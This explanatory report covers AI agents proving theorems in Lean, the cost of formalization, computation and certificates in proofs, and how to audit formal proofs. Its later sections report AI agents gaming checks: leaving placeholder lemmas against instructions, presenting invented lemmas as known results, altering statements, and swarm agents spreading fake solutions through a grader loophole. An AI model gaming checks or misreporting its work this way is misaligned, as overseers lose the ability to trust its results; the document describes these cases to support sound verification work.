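The second experiment used the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of number sequences and conjectures about them. Gemini translated 492 open conjectures into Lean. The agent first had to prove test lemmas about the first few terms of each sequence. It then proved 44 of the conjectures (9%). Human reviewers found these 44 correctly formalized and previously unproved.

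Mathematicians also used the agent in their own research. Researchers left the step sizes of a known optimization method open for the agent to choose, and it proved that the method converges faster than anyone had shown. For a problem posed by the mathematician Ben Green, the agent first solved a version about real-valued functions, but Green had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that the counterexample is valid.

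### How the basic agent compared

After the experiments, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the simpler agents on the nine Erdős statements that agent D had proved. The basic agent proved all nine. Among the six that the team compares in detail, agent D cost between a fifth and half as much as the simpler agents on the two hardest, problems 125 and 138, and about twice as much on the others. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic loop with smaller Gemini models proved any of the nine.

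A strong model therefore mattered more to the basic loop's success than the additions did. The comparison may even favor agent D, because it includes only problems that D had solved. The basic agent might have solved some of the 344 problems that D failed, but it wasn't run on them.

The team also examined agent D's best partial proofs for a sample of the problems it failed to solve. Often, a single lemma still marked `sorry` restated the whole theorem. The agent did this even when told not to. Other partial proofs relied on lemmas that the agent had made up but described as known results. A reader might have believed these claims in a written proof, but the proofs could not pass in Lean because the `sorry` remained in the file.

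### What later systems have reached

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, August 2026) reported that a much simpler agent did better on the same 492 conjectures. The agent had a command line, a text editor and a display of its remaining budget. With Claude Opus 4.8 and at most $50 per conjecture, it resolved 147, compared with 44 for AlphaProof Nexus. Rechecking the submissions with a second program reduced the 147 to 144.

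Some of the improvement probably came from the newer model. Some could also have come from faulty statements, which tend to be easier to prove or disprove, since Adamczewski did not have people review the translations. Tsoukalas's team had done so for its 44 proofs. In a better-controlled comparison, Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on five of the Erdős problems with the same model as AlphaProof Nexus, and h1 gave better results for the money than the full agent. This leaves little reason to use the more elaborate design, even on hard problems.

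Successful runs with Opus 4.8 cost $10 on average. If all 345 failed runs had used their full $50 budget, the total cost would be about $127 per solved conjecture. The share of conjectures solved rises by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in budget. On a random sample of 100 conjectures, with a budget of up to $200 each, the best model, Claude Fable 5, resolved 44.

Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 on 236 problems listed as open in Formal Conjectures. It settled eight, including variants of two Erdős problems and a question about whether a certain highly entangled quantum state exists. It also exposed several faulty formal statements by disproving them. One misstated the Poincaré conjecture, which was proved two decades ago, by omitting a hypothesis.

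Many of the conjectures in these experiments had received little attention, and success is much rarer on famous problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, released in September 2026, Bloom chose problems for their difficulty and interest. Each model had up to $300 and 72 hours per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the four other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that such scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument but fail to formalize it within the budget.

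### How far the cost has fallen

Formalizing a proof that people already know has become dramatically cheaper:

| Theorem | Completed | Lines of code | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture (the densest way to stack equal spheres) | 2014 | 500,000 | About 20 work-years |
| Main theorem of the Liquid Tensor Experiment | July 2022 | – | 19 months, at least 20 people |
| Densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions | March 2026 | 500,000, later cut to 200,000 | Announced about a week after the 8-dimensional case |
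| Fermat's Last Theorem | September 2026 | 13 million | 11 days |
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on fluid flow | Autumn 2026 | 414,000 | About 48 hours |

Hales, who led the project on the Kepler conjecture, gives the figures for it and for sphere packing and Fermat. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) gives the dates and contributors for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which began when the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a proof he was not sure was correct. People did the Kepler and Liquid Tensor projects largely by hand, and AI wrote the code for the other three. The AI company Math Inc. did sphere packing, Anthropic did Fermat, and Armstrong and collaborators did the theorem on fluid flow.

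Work-years and days of computing are different units, so their ratio would not be meaningful. Lines of code are a poor measure of how much mathematics a project covers. Math Inc.'s code for 24 dimensions shrank by 60% when people and programs pruned it, and the Fermat code is about five times as long as all of Mathlib. The later projects also benefited from Mathlib, which hundreds of people had been building since 2017.

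Prices have fallen far enough for individual mathematicians to formalize their own work. In two or three weeks, Armstrong and his collaborators formalized more than half a dozen research results, including a 145-page paper in about 36 hours. He uses several $200 AI subscriptions and a server. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recalls that formalizing a paper with AI was "far from trivial" as late as February and produced very poor code. By November, Liehr and colleagues were publishing basic prompts that they say work for any paper under 150 pages that relies only on Mathlib and its own contents.

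These mathematicians were early adopters who formalized work they understood well, and they report mainly their successes. Formalizing someone else's paper in a less developed field would probably take longer, especially if its proof had gaps.

### Costs after the proof exists

Anyone who wants to confirm a proof has to compile it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports on his Xena blog that he quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's Fermat code on his own machine. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most proofs are far smaller, but when Armstrong's agents compile in parallel, even one or two large projects can overload the many-processor server he uses.

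People also have to read the statement and its definitions. Authors can learn to do this quickly for their own results. Taylor, who describes himself as probably the worst student in his Lean course, found that after about ten hours of classes he could check that his papers had been formalized correctly. Reading takes much longer when the statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, as with the finite simple groups.

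Formal proofs need upkeep because Lean and Mathlib keep changing, and code written for one version may not compile with a later one. *Lean Pool* (2026) lists Lean versions from 4.6 to 4.33 for the projects in an archive of formal mathematics. AI maintains the archive and keeps its copies working with the latest Mathlib. The archive now holds 406 projects with about 14.9 million lines of code, so adding the Fermat proof alone would nearly double its size.

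A proof needed only to confirm one theorem can stay usable with an old version of Lean, but reusing its lemmas in later work is harder. According to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), a team already formalizing the sphere-packing theorem in eight dimensions tried to clean up Math Inc.'s AI-written proof for their project. This was so much trouble that the team threw the code away and wrote their own, with help from AI. Avigad and colleagues expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value either.

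Their argument depends on nobody having seriously doubted these theorems, so the main reason to formalize them was reuse. A new result with an unreadable written proof is different, because people need to know whether it is true. Avigad and colleagues accept this for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and consider its Lean proof important evidence of correctness. Messy code can therefore be good enough for checking AI-written mathematics, provided that the statement is readable and the proof compiles.

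### How much mathematics the libraries cover

According to Taylor, Mathlib covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate mathematics and some research topics. In May 2026, AlphaProof Nexus did best in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization. Tsoukalas and colleagues note that Mathlib is well developed in these areas.

When a definition is missing, someone has to write it before anyone can state a theorem that uses it. When a standard theorem is missing, one can still state results that depend on it, but the model has to prove the theorem before it can fully prove those results. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that this can take more work than formalizing the new argument. For example, a paper might use one line to cite a well-known result whose proof takes 50 pages. A human referee would accept the citation, but Lean requires either the full proof or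 an extra axiom.

*AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested models on 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources. Mathematicians wrote the formal statements, and the models received the written proofs but had to build any missing definitions and lemmas. Success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether a model could build these missing pieces, and different models struggled with largely the same tasks. This suggests that a field can become much easier to formalize once someone has added its basic theory to a library.

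Mathematicians and AI companies are building formal libraries in different ways. Taylor's colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz began a library for Banach lattices, a branch of analysis, that he designed for others to build on. He had its core theory in place within two months. Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups uses Tau Ceti, an AI-written library that covers material missing from Mathlib. AI-written libraries can grow faster, but their definitions need more checking.

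OpenAI's October release gives a rough idea of how many new AI results come with a formal proof. About 45% of the papers had Lean code, but some of that code left out the main theorem, so roughly 39% had a formal proof of their main result. This partly reflects timing, since Xena's impression is that OpenAI released the papers before it had finished formalizing them. Current tools may still be able to formalize the other 61%.

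### Current standing on leaderboards

lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* ranks systems by how many hard theorems they have proved in Lean. In late November 2026, Axiom's prover was first with 264. At the beginning of June, the leader had been ByteDance's Seed Prover with 45. The organizers keep adding problems, so the two counts do not come from a fixed test. The theorems that Axiom's prover has proved include the existence of exotic spheres in seven dimensions, which have the same overall shape as an ordinary sphere but a different notion of smoothness. Another says that crystals can have exactly 230 types of symmetry.

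According to lean-eval, most of the problems already have published proofs and can be stated with Mathlib's definitions plus about a page of additions. The leaderboard therefore measures formalization more than discovery and favors fields that Mathlib already covers. Participants submit finished proofs, and the score does not account for cost or code quality.

Tests with a fixed set of problems show more clearly what is still difficult. The table shows h1's results from October 2026, with one run per problem. The runs used GPT-5.5 for PutnamBench and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other tests, so newer models may do better.

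| Test | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench (undergraduate competition) | 672 | 670 |
| FATE-X (algebra at or above the level of PhD exams) | 100 | 90 |
| FC100-solved (research conjectures with known solutions) | 100 | 78 |
| FormalQualBench (theorems at the level of PhD exams) | 23 | 14 |

Moalla and colleagues consider the two remaining PutnamBench problems unsolvable as stated. Cheap models now do almost as well. *Eureka* also solved 670 problems with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model with no special training for the task. With an earlier version of that model, h1 solved 598 problems at about $1.08 each, counting the failures.

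## Putting a computation inside a formal proof

Some proofs depend on calculations that are too long to write out. According to the four-color theorem, four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Its proof requires a computer to check hundreds of configurations, each with many cases. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture also relies on long computations. Beeson recounts in *Mixing Computations and Proofs* that the referees recommended Hales's original article for publication but would not certify the proof, because they had doubts about those computations.

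A proof assistant is stricter than a referee and does not accept Mathematica's output as a step in a proof. Suppose a program calculates f(a) and prints b. Barendregt and Wiedijk explain in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that before a formal proof can use this result, someone has to define f in the formal language, prove that f(a) = b, and prove that this equation bears on the theorem. If f is a primality test, for example, the last step is to prove that f returns "yes" only for primes. That proof covers every input, so each new calculation needs only a proof of f(a) = b.

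### Believing, checking or running the program

Beeson credits Henk Barendregt with naming three ways to combine calculation and proof: the believer's, the skeptic's and the autarkic (self-sufficient) way.

A believer uses an outside program and assumes its answer is right. This takes no extra work, but the theorem is then only as reliable as the program. Beeson considers this approach too dangerous with most algebra systems.

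A skeptic has the proof assistant check the answer. One method is to repeat the whole calculation as a series of logical steps. This can take so many steps that the proof assistant discards each one after checking it. The other method is to check a certificate. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 240 and 46 is 2, and supplies −9 and 47 as the certificate. Since −9 × 240 + 47 × 46 = 2, any number that divides both 240 and 46 also divides 2, so no common divisor is larger than 2. The proof assistant only has to confirm this equation and that 2 divides both numbers, regardless of how the program found −9 and 47.

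In the autarkic approach, someone writes the program in the proof assistant's own language, proves it correct and runs it there. *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* (Barendregt, 2007) gives a small example, the formula p ↔ (p ↔ (p ↔ …)) with twelve p's, where ↔ means "has the same truth value as". Proving it directly from the axioms of logic would take many steps. But p ↔ p is true, and putting two more p's in front of such a formula never changes its truth value. By induction, every formula of this kind with an even number of p's is true, so the only thing left to calculate is that 12 = 2 × 6.

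A formal proof can include a computation only if the proof assistant accepts calculation as part of a proof. Barendregt calls this the Poincaré principle. For example, a proof of a statement about 4 also counts as a proof of the same statement about 2 + 2, because calculating 2 + 2 gives 4. Lean's kernel follows this principle.

Georges Gonthier used the autarkic approach on a large scale in his formal proof of the four-color theorem. In Coq, he proved the correctness of a program that tests whether a configuration is reducible, meaning it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. For one configuration that Beeson describes, the formal proof then has only two logical steps, which Coq took an hour to check. A proof by hand would go through more than 20 million cases.

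### A finite claim proved by evaluation

The claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, which a short Python program can test, becomes a theorem in Lean with a one-line proof:

```
theorem values_prime : ∀ n < 40, Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := by
  decide +kernel
```

The `decide` tactic looks for a decision procedure, a program that returns either "true" with a proof of the statement or "false" with a proof of its negation. Here Lean builds one from parts in its libraries. One part handles "for all n < 40" by trying each case, and another tests whether a number is prime. Both come with proofs that they are correct. Lean then runs the combined procedure, and if it returns "true", the accompanying proof completes the theorem. With 41 in place of 40, the tactic would fail, because n = 40 gives 41 × 41.

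Without the `+kernel` option, Lean evaluates the procedure twice, first in the elaborator, which translates what the user writes into full formal terms, and then in the kernel. With the option, only the kernel evaluates it. This calculation is small enough for the kernel, since even dividing each of the 40 values by every smaller number from 2 upwards would take fewer than 23,000 divisions in total.

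Evaluation can also get stuck when a procedure calls itself and needs a proof that it eventually stops. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that `decide` might fail on such procedures, because evaluating them requires evaluating that proof too. This kind of failure is not evidence for or against the statement.

### A factorization checked by multiplying out

For a factorization, it is usually easier to leave the search outside Lean:

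```
example (x : ℤ) : x^4 + 4 = (x^2 + 2*x + 2) * (x^2 - 2*x + 2) := by
  ring
```

An algebra system, a language model or a person can find the two factors. The `ring` tactic then proves the equation using the ordinary laws of algebra, such as a(b + c) = ab + ac, and the kernel checks the proof. Nobody has to trust the source of the factors, because `ring` would fail if one of them had 3x instead of 2x. The equation also implies that x⁴ + 4 is never prime when x is a whole number above 1, because both factors are then greater than 1.

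Multiplying the factors of a polynomial together can confirm that they give the original polynomial, but not that they cannot be split further. In Beeson's example, Sage factors t¹¹⁹ − 1 into polynomials of degrees 1, 6, 16 and 96, and multiplying them leaves open whether any of them can be factored again. One way to establish both is to prove the factoring algorithm itself correct. *A Verified Implementation of the Berlekamp–Zassenhaus Factorization Algorithm*, by Divasón, Joosten and colleagues, does this in Isabelle for polynomials in one variable with integer coefficients.

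Harrison and Théry (1998), in *A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple*, applied the same division between searching and checking to integrals. The algebra system Maple found an integral, and the proof assistant HOL differentiated it to check whether the result was the original function. For the integral of sin³ x, the derivative of Maple's answer was a different-looking expression in sines and cosines, so they needed a further procedure, which called Maple again, to prove that the two expressions were equal.

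### Kernel evaluation and compiled evaluation

The kernel evaluates a procedure by rewriting a formal expression step by step, which is slow for large calculations. Lean can instead compile the procedure into machine code. The user requests this with `decide +native` or the tactic `native_decide`. Lean runs the compiled program and, if it returns "true", adds an axiom stating that result. Breitner (2026) announced this design in *Heads up* in February. Previously, the kernel called the compiled code. The Lean manual describes compiled evaluation as potentially "significantly more efficient" but gives no timings, and the gain depends on the calculation.

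The drawback is that users have to trust much more software. With `decide +kernel`, they trust only the kernel, though this includes fast routines for arithmetic with large numbers, which usually come from an outside library called GMP. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), Lean now requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer by default because bugs in earlier versions could, in rare cases, make Lean accept false results.

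Users of `decide +native` also trust the Lean compiler and any replacement code. A library's author can tell the compiler to run a faster program in place of a definition, and Lean does not always require a proof that the two give the same results. Suppose a library replaced its primality test with a faster one that wrongly accepted 1,681. Compiled evaluation would then accept the false claim that 1,681 is prime, while the kernel, which uses the original definition, would reject it.

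Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objects that users are therefore trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler", not just the compiler. The manual describes standard tactics that use compiled evaluation internally as less of a concern, since the additional code they rely on is fixed and people have examined it. A theorem's list of axioms shows whether its proof used compiled evaluation. Moreira-Rosa (2025), in *About native_decide*, notes that Mathlib does not allow `native_decide`. He uses it as a stopgap while working on a proof that the kernel can check.

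Large human projects have made the same compromise. Part of the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture used Isabelle, which translated formulas into a programming language, ran them and accepted the results as theorems. Beeson calls it a "minor scandal" that the autarkic approach depends in practice on trusting a translator, a compiler and an operating system. But he points out that these are well-tested general tools, and that trusting them is better than trusting a new program written for one mathematical problem.

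### Certificates from solvers

Certificates keep the kernel's work small only when checking is much cheaper than searching. How much cheaper depends on the type of claim:

| Claim | Certificate | Size | Work to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logical formula can be true | A value for each variable | One bit per variable | One pass through the formula |
| A logical formula can never be true | A chain of deductions | Sometimes exponential in the length of the formula | Sometimes as much as the search |
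| A polynomial is never negative | Squares that add up to it | Small for few variables, but grows quickly | Expanding the squares |
| A sum has a given value for every n | A fraction made of polynomials | Often one line | Simplifying one equation |

A SAT solver searches for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions. No values of a and b satisfy all four of the conditions "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b", and a certificate proving this needs only two lines. The first line is "a", because if a were false, the first condition would require b to be true and the second would require it to be false. The second line is "contradiction", because if a is true, the third condition requires b to be true and the fourth requires it to be false. A checker confirms each line using the original conditions and the lines before it, without searching.

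Lean's `bv_decide` tactic uses this method for statements about binary numbers of fixed length. An outside SAT solver does the search and returns a certificate. A participant in Breitner's discussion explains that users don't have to trust the solver, but they do have to trust the code that checks the certificate, because it runs outside the kernel. *A Matter of Trust* (Keller, 2013) describes a similar connection between Coq and outside solvers.

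For inequalities, a common certificate is a sum of squares. Beeson takes this example from a tutorial for the proof assistant HOL Light:

```
x⁴ + 2x²z + x² − 2xyz + 2y²z² + 2yz² + 2z² − 2x + 2yz + 1 ≥ 0
```

It is hard to see why this should hold for all real x, y and z. But the left side equals

```
(x² + z)² + (x − yz − 1)² + (yz + z)²
```

and squares are never negative. Anyone can check this by expanding the three squares, and `ring` can do the same in Lean. HOL Light relies on an outside numerical optimizer to find the squares. Because the optimizer returns approximate decimals, a program has to turn them into exact fractions before the two sides can match exactly.

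If a polynomial of degree four in three variables is a sum of squares, it needs at most ten squares. With ten variables and degree ten, the search may have to determine about 4.5 million coefficients. Some polynomials, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are never negative but are not sums of squares, so they need a more complicated certificate.

Certificates for sums can be remarkably short. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k objects from n. The squares C(n, 0)² + C(n, 1)² + … + C(n, n)² add up to C(2n, n) for every n. To prove this, divide each square by C(2n, n) and call the result F(n, k). The claim is then that F(n, k), summed over k, always gives 1. The certificate is a single fraction:

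```
R(n, k) = −k²(3n − 2k + 3) / (2(2n + 1)(n − k + 1)²)
```

Let G(n, k) be R(n, k) × F(n, k). Then

```
F(n + 1, k) − F(n, k) = G(n, k + 1) − G(n, k)
```

Dividing this equation by F(n, k) leaves only fractions made of polynomials, so checking it is routine algebra. When the equations for all k are added, each value of G on the right appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, which is called telescoping. The sum for n + 1 therefore equals the sum for n. Since the sum is 1 for n = 0, it is 1 for every n.

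One line thus proves infinitely many equations, but it doesn't cover the end of the range, because the denominator of R is zero when k = n + 1. Lean defines division by zero as 0, which makes the equation false for n = k = 0, where the left side is −1/2 and the right side is 0. A formal proof has to treat this case separately, for example by canceling the zero in the denominator before defining G. Beeson reports that when John Harrison tried to check certificates of this type in HOL Light, he found flaws in the original proofs that were not trivial to correct.

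The same idea works for recurrences, which relate the value of a sum at n to its values at n + 1, n + 2 and so on. The certificate shows that the right combination of terms telescopes. For sums over several variables, these certificates can be very long.

### Where certificates run out

Certificates for neighboring cases of the same problem can differ greatly in size. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to show that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete Pythagorean triple (whole numbers with a² + b² = c²), but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The certificate for 7,824 lists each number's group and fits in one kilobyte. The proof for 7,825 takes up 200 terabytes (Paulson, 2023, *When is a computer proof a proof?*), about 200 billion times as much. Reading it at a gigabyte per second would take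 more than two days. Specialized checkers can process a proof of this size in pieces, but it is far too large to put into Lean's kernel as an ordinary proof.

For other calculations, checking the result means doing the work again. Paulson mentions the prime 2⁸²⁵⁸⁹⁹³³ − 1, which has 24,862,048 digits and was the largest known when he wrote. The standard test for primes of this form does about 82.6 million squarings, mostly of numbers about as long as the prime itself. One can prove in Lean that the test is correct, but running it in the kernel would be impractical. Paulson thinks that most facts people learn from calculations have no short proofs. No general remedy is possible, because for some n there is a theorem of length n whose shortest proof has a length of at least n to the power n!, a result Barendregt derives from Alan Turing's work.

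Algebra systems present a different problem because many of their results come without a certificate. Many of their steps hold only under certain conditions, and Beeson explains that Mathematica, Maple and Sage cannot track these conditions accurately and have no command to display them. Lewis (2021) adds that algebra systems may, without warning, treat small terms at the end of a series as zero or switch to numerical approximation. A proof assistant cannot accept such a step, and the algebra system's output may not contain enough information to justify it.

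A correct certificate can also be used wrongly if a condition is missing. The ordinary integral of 1/x from −1 to 1 does not exist, because 1/x is unbounded near 0. But the derivative of ln |x| is 1/x, and substituting the limits into ln |x| gives ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. In HOL Light, the rule for differentiating ln x requires x to be positive, so the proof assistant would reject this mistake. Similarly, substituting a value into an equation can prove that it is a solution, but not that it is the only one.

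One response is to build an algebra system inside a proof assistant, as Kaliszyk and Wiedijk did, so that the assistant validates every simplification. However, *Deciding Univariate Polynomial Problems Using Untrusted Certificates in Isabelle/HOL* observes that outside solvers often run much faster than verified ones because their developers have tuned them thoroughly. This is a good reason to use an outside solver whenever it can supply a certificate.

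AI-written mathematics often contains algebra-system code without a formal proof. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) examined 137 AI-assisted submissions to eight research-level problems about formulas for mathematical constants. Of these, 120 included code, and reviewers judged the code complete and correct in 25, all of which included Lean. Without Lean, the code verified the written proof only partially at best, often because it tested only some of the steps. The calculations themselves may still have been correct. Sorani and colleagues suggest connecting algebra systems, proof assistants and language models more closely, so that verified calculations can become steps in a formal proof.

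## Auditing a formal proof and the software that checks it

A Lean file can compile without proving the theorem its author announced. It may contain a placeholder, an extra axiom or an altered definition, or it may exploit a bug in Lean. Human authors rarely do this on purpose, since most want to know whether their theorem is true. But a model that keeps trying until its file compiles may find a loophole before it finds a proof. An audit checks for these faults, and it has to run where the model cannot interfere with it.

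### The steps of an audit

A full audit has five steps:

| Step | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Build the code in a sandbox | Missing files, proofs that do not compile | Placeholders, proofs of the wrong theorem |
| Compare the theorem with a fixed challenge file | Changed statements and definitions, extra hypotheses | Mistakes in the challenge file |
| List the axioms | Placeholders, extra axioms, compiled evaluation | Shortcuts in definitions |
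| Replay the proof in a clean process | Tampering with Lean during compilation | Bugs in the kernel |
| Recheck it with an independent checker | Bugs in only one of the two programs | Bugs in both programs |

The build needs a sandbox, a restricted environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean compiles it. These include tactics, but a file could also contain a program that deletes the user's files. In his post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard says this is why he put Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox before trying to compile it.

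The auditor must also check that the build covers all the files. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents translated a C compiler and its correctness proof from Rocq into Lean. The whole project appeared to build, but its main file imported none of the translated files, so Lean had compiled only the main file. The same audit found 1,091 propositions that had turned into `True`, a statement provable in one step. A complete build would not have revealed these, because a proof of `True` is valid.

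Comparing the theorem with a fixed statement does reveal them. Telling an agent to leave the statement alone is not enough, because the agent may change it by accident. *FormaTheoria* (2026) adds that reading the source code does not reliably reveal such a change, since programs inside a Lean file can change what the rest of the file means. Its system therefore fingerprints every statement, using the kernel's data, before an agent starts and again whenever the agent stops. If any fingerprint has changed, the system rejects the work and tells the agent to restore the original statement.

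The comparison also catches theorems that hold only under extra conditions. An agent that cannot prove a lemma may add it to the theorem as a hypothesis. The list of axioms does not show the gap, because the missing lemma is now part of the statement. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) gives an audit procedure for a project formalizing a result about quantum computing. Auditors compare each Lean statement with the one in the original paper, looking for extra hypotheses and weaker conclusions. They also search the code for words such as "bridge", "residual" and "assumptions", which can mark a result that depends on something unproved.

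Counting the theorems Lean has accepted is a poor substitute for this comparison. *ProofVMM* (2026) examines a contribution to the proof platform Prove2Me for which the kernel had accepted 21 auxiliary theorems, but none of them was part of a proof of the main target, which remained open.

The list of axioms should contain only the three standard ones. The auditor should look for `sorryAx`, which marks a missing proof, and for compiled evaluation. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that bugs in compiled code, and in the faster programs that can replace a definition, have led to proofs of contradictions. Any other axiom needs a good reason. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) could imagine accepting an axiom that stands for an important earlier result too hard to formalize, but he thinks every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

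Searching the text for the placeholder `sorry` is less reliable than listing the axioms. The search can raise false alarms because the files that state a challenge can contain deliberate placeholders, which don't indicate gaps in the proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) explains this for the ten results that OpenAI released before the October papers. A text search can also miss a placeholder that Lean has inserted without the word appearing in the file.

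Replaying the proof is necessary because a program inside the file runs in the same process as Lean and can interfere with it, for example by changing what `#print axioms` displays. To rule this out, the auditor exports the finished proof as plain data and passes it to the kernel in a fresh process, where the programs in the original file do not run.

Check marks in an editor are much weaker evidence. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits got Lean's editor to show them beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using a bug it had found while reviewing code with GPT-5.6. Trail of Bits explains in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that the bug was in a function that handles text and that the kernel was not at fault. A replay in a clean process should therefore expose such a fake.

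For the last step, the auditor gives the exported proof to an independent checker. The main one for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. *Checker "nanoda"* is a page on Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs checkers on valid and invalid proofs and publishes the results. Rechecking takes little time and memory for most projects. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, another Rust checker checked all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes, using 6.3 gigabytes of memory. It neither accepted nor rejected the code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes and Euler results, so very large proofs can still be a problem.

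### How comparator works

A free tool called comparator carries out most of the audit automatically. Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, explains that it needs two Lean files. The person who wants the proof writes the challenge file, which states the theorem and leaves out the proof:

```
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_odds (a b : ℕ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
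```

Whoever offers a proof supplies the solution file, which repeats the theorem with a real proof in place of `sorry`. A short configuration file names the two files, the theorem and the axioms that the proof may use:

```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["sum_of_odds"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
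  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The last line turns on the optional second check by nanoda. Comparator then goes through these steps:

1. It builds the challenge file in a sandbox and exports the result as data.
2. It does the same with the solution file.
3. It checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition the statement uses, is the same in both exports.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
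5. It replays the solution in Lean's kernel and, if the user has asked for this, in nanoda.

Comparator works from the exports because Lean's compiled files are riskier to open. A program that opens a compiled file copies it directly into its own memory, which an attacker can exploit.

If every step succeeds, the solution proves the agreed statement from the permitted axioms, provided that four assumptions hold. The challenge file and everything it imports must be trustworthy, the sandbox must work, and Lean's kernel must be correct (or, with the second check turned on, at least one of Lean's kernel and nanoda). The user also must not have compiled the solution outside the sandbox beforehand, because a malicious solution could have altered the challenge file. This is an easy mistake to make, since people naturally compile a new proof to see whether it works.

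Comparator cannot judge a definition that the challenge leaves open. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who wants to know whether it is true might write this challenge:

```
def answer : Prop := sorry

theorem settled : Goldbach ↔ answer := sorry
```

The intended solution replaces the first `sorry` with `True` or `False` and proves that the conjecture is equivalent to that value. But a solution could define `answer` as `Goldbach` and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so Lean's documentation requires a person or another program to check every such definition as well.

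People have used comparator for both human and AI projects. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a human formalization of a theorem about when a function equals the sum of its waves. The team put the main theorems, and all the definitions those theorems need beyond Mathlib, in one 170-line file, which is less than a hundredth of the project's code. Comparator confirms that the project proves exactly what the file states, so a reader who trusts the tool only has to study those 170 lines.

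In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), agents search for efficient quantum algorithms and prove in Lean that they work. The agents could cheat by weakening a theorem, changing a definition, adding an axiom or misreporting how many resources an algorithm needs. Comparator therefore checks every submission outside the agents' environment, against a specification they cannot change. Each submission must also include a proof of its claimed resource use. Researchers need to read only the specification, which they revise if an agent finds a loophole.

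### Shortcuts and placeholders in model-written proofs

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites two studies in which models got past weaker checks than these. In one, a grader accepted 34 of 71 Lean tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. In the other, 19 of 44 proofs that compiled relied on a placeholder.

The 34 tasks come from an experiment at Google DeepMind by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues. They gave 71 conjectures from Formal Conjectures to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt to cheat would earn no credit. The agents could message one another, and the system copied every accepted solution into a library they could all read.

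According to the paper's summary, quoted in skybrian's forum post *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, the agents started cheating when they reached the harder open conjectures. One agent found a gap in the simple program that graded the proofs. The technology site tbreak reports that fake solutions to all the remaining problems then spread through the library within 27 minutes. Some of the other agents examined the fakes, warned their peers, stopped working and filed complaints, but nobody was monitoring the complaints.

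The 71 tasks are all those the agents received, so at least 48% of the accepted solutions were fake, and more if any tasks remained unsolved. The figure is better evidence of how far exploitation of a single gap can spread when agents learn from one another's accepted work than of how often models cheat, because the fakes were copies of one discovery.

A shortcut in a definition can make a hard theorem trivial, as happened by accident with the faulty definition of a perfect number. Gusev and Bernal Neira explain that this kind of shortcut changes what the statement means but leaves the proof valid, so the list of axioms looks normal. Comparing the file with a fixed challenge would catch the altered definition unless the challenge left that definition open.

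The 19 proofs come from Vamshi and Yang (2026), *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. They tested three small models that specialize in Lean proofs, and compared independent attempts with a search that breaks a theorem into smaller goals. To audit the results, they added `#print axioms` to every proof that had compiled, then recompiled it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had produced PutnamBench proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, although the evaluation software had searched for `sorry` and found nothing. The table shows how many of the 659 problems the model seemed to solve before the audit.

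| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Relied on a placeholder | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
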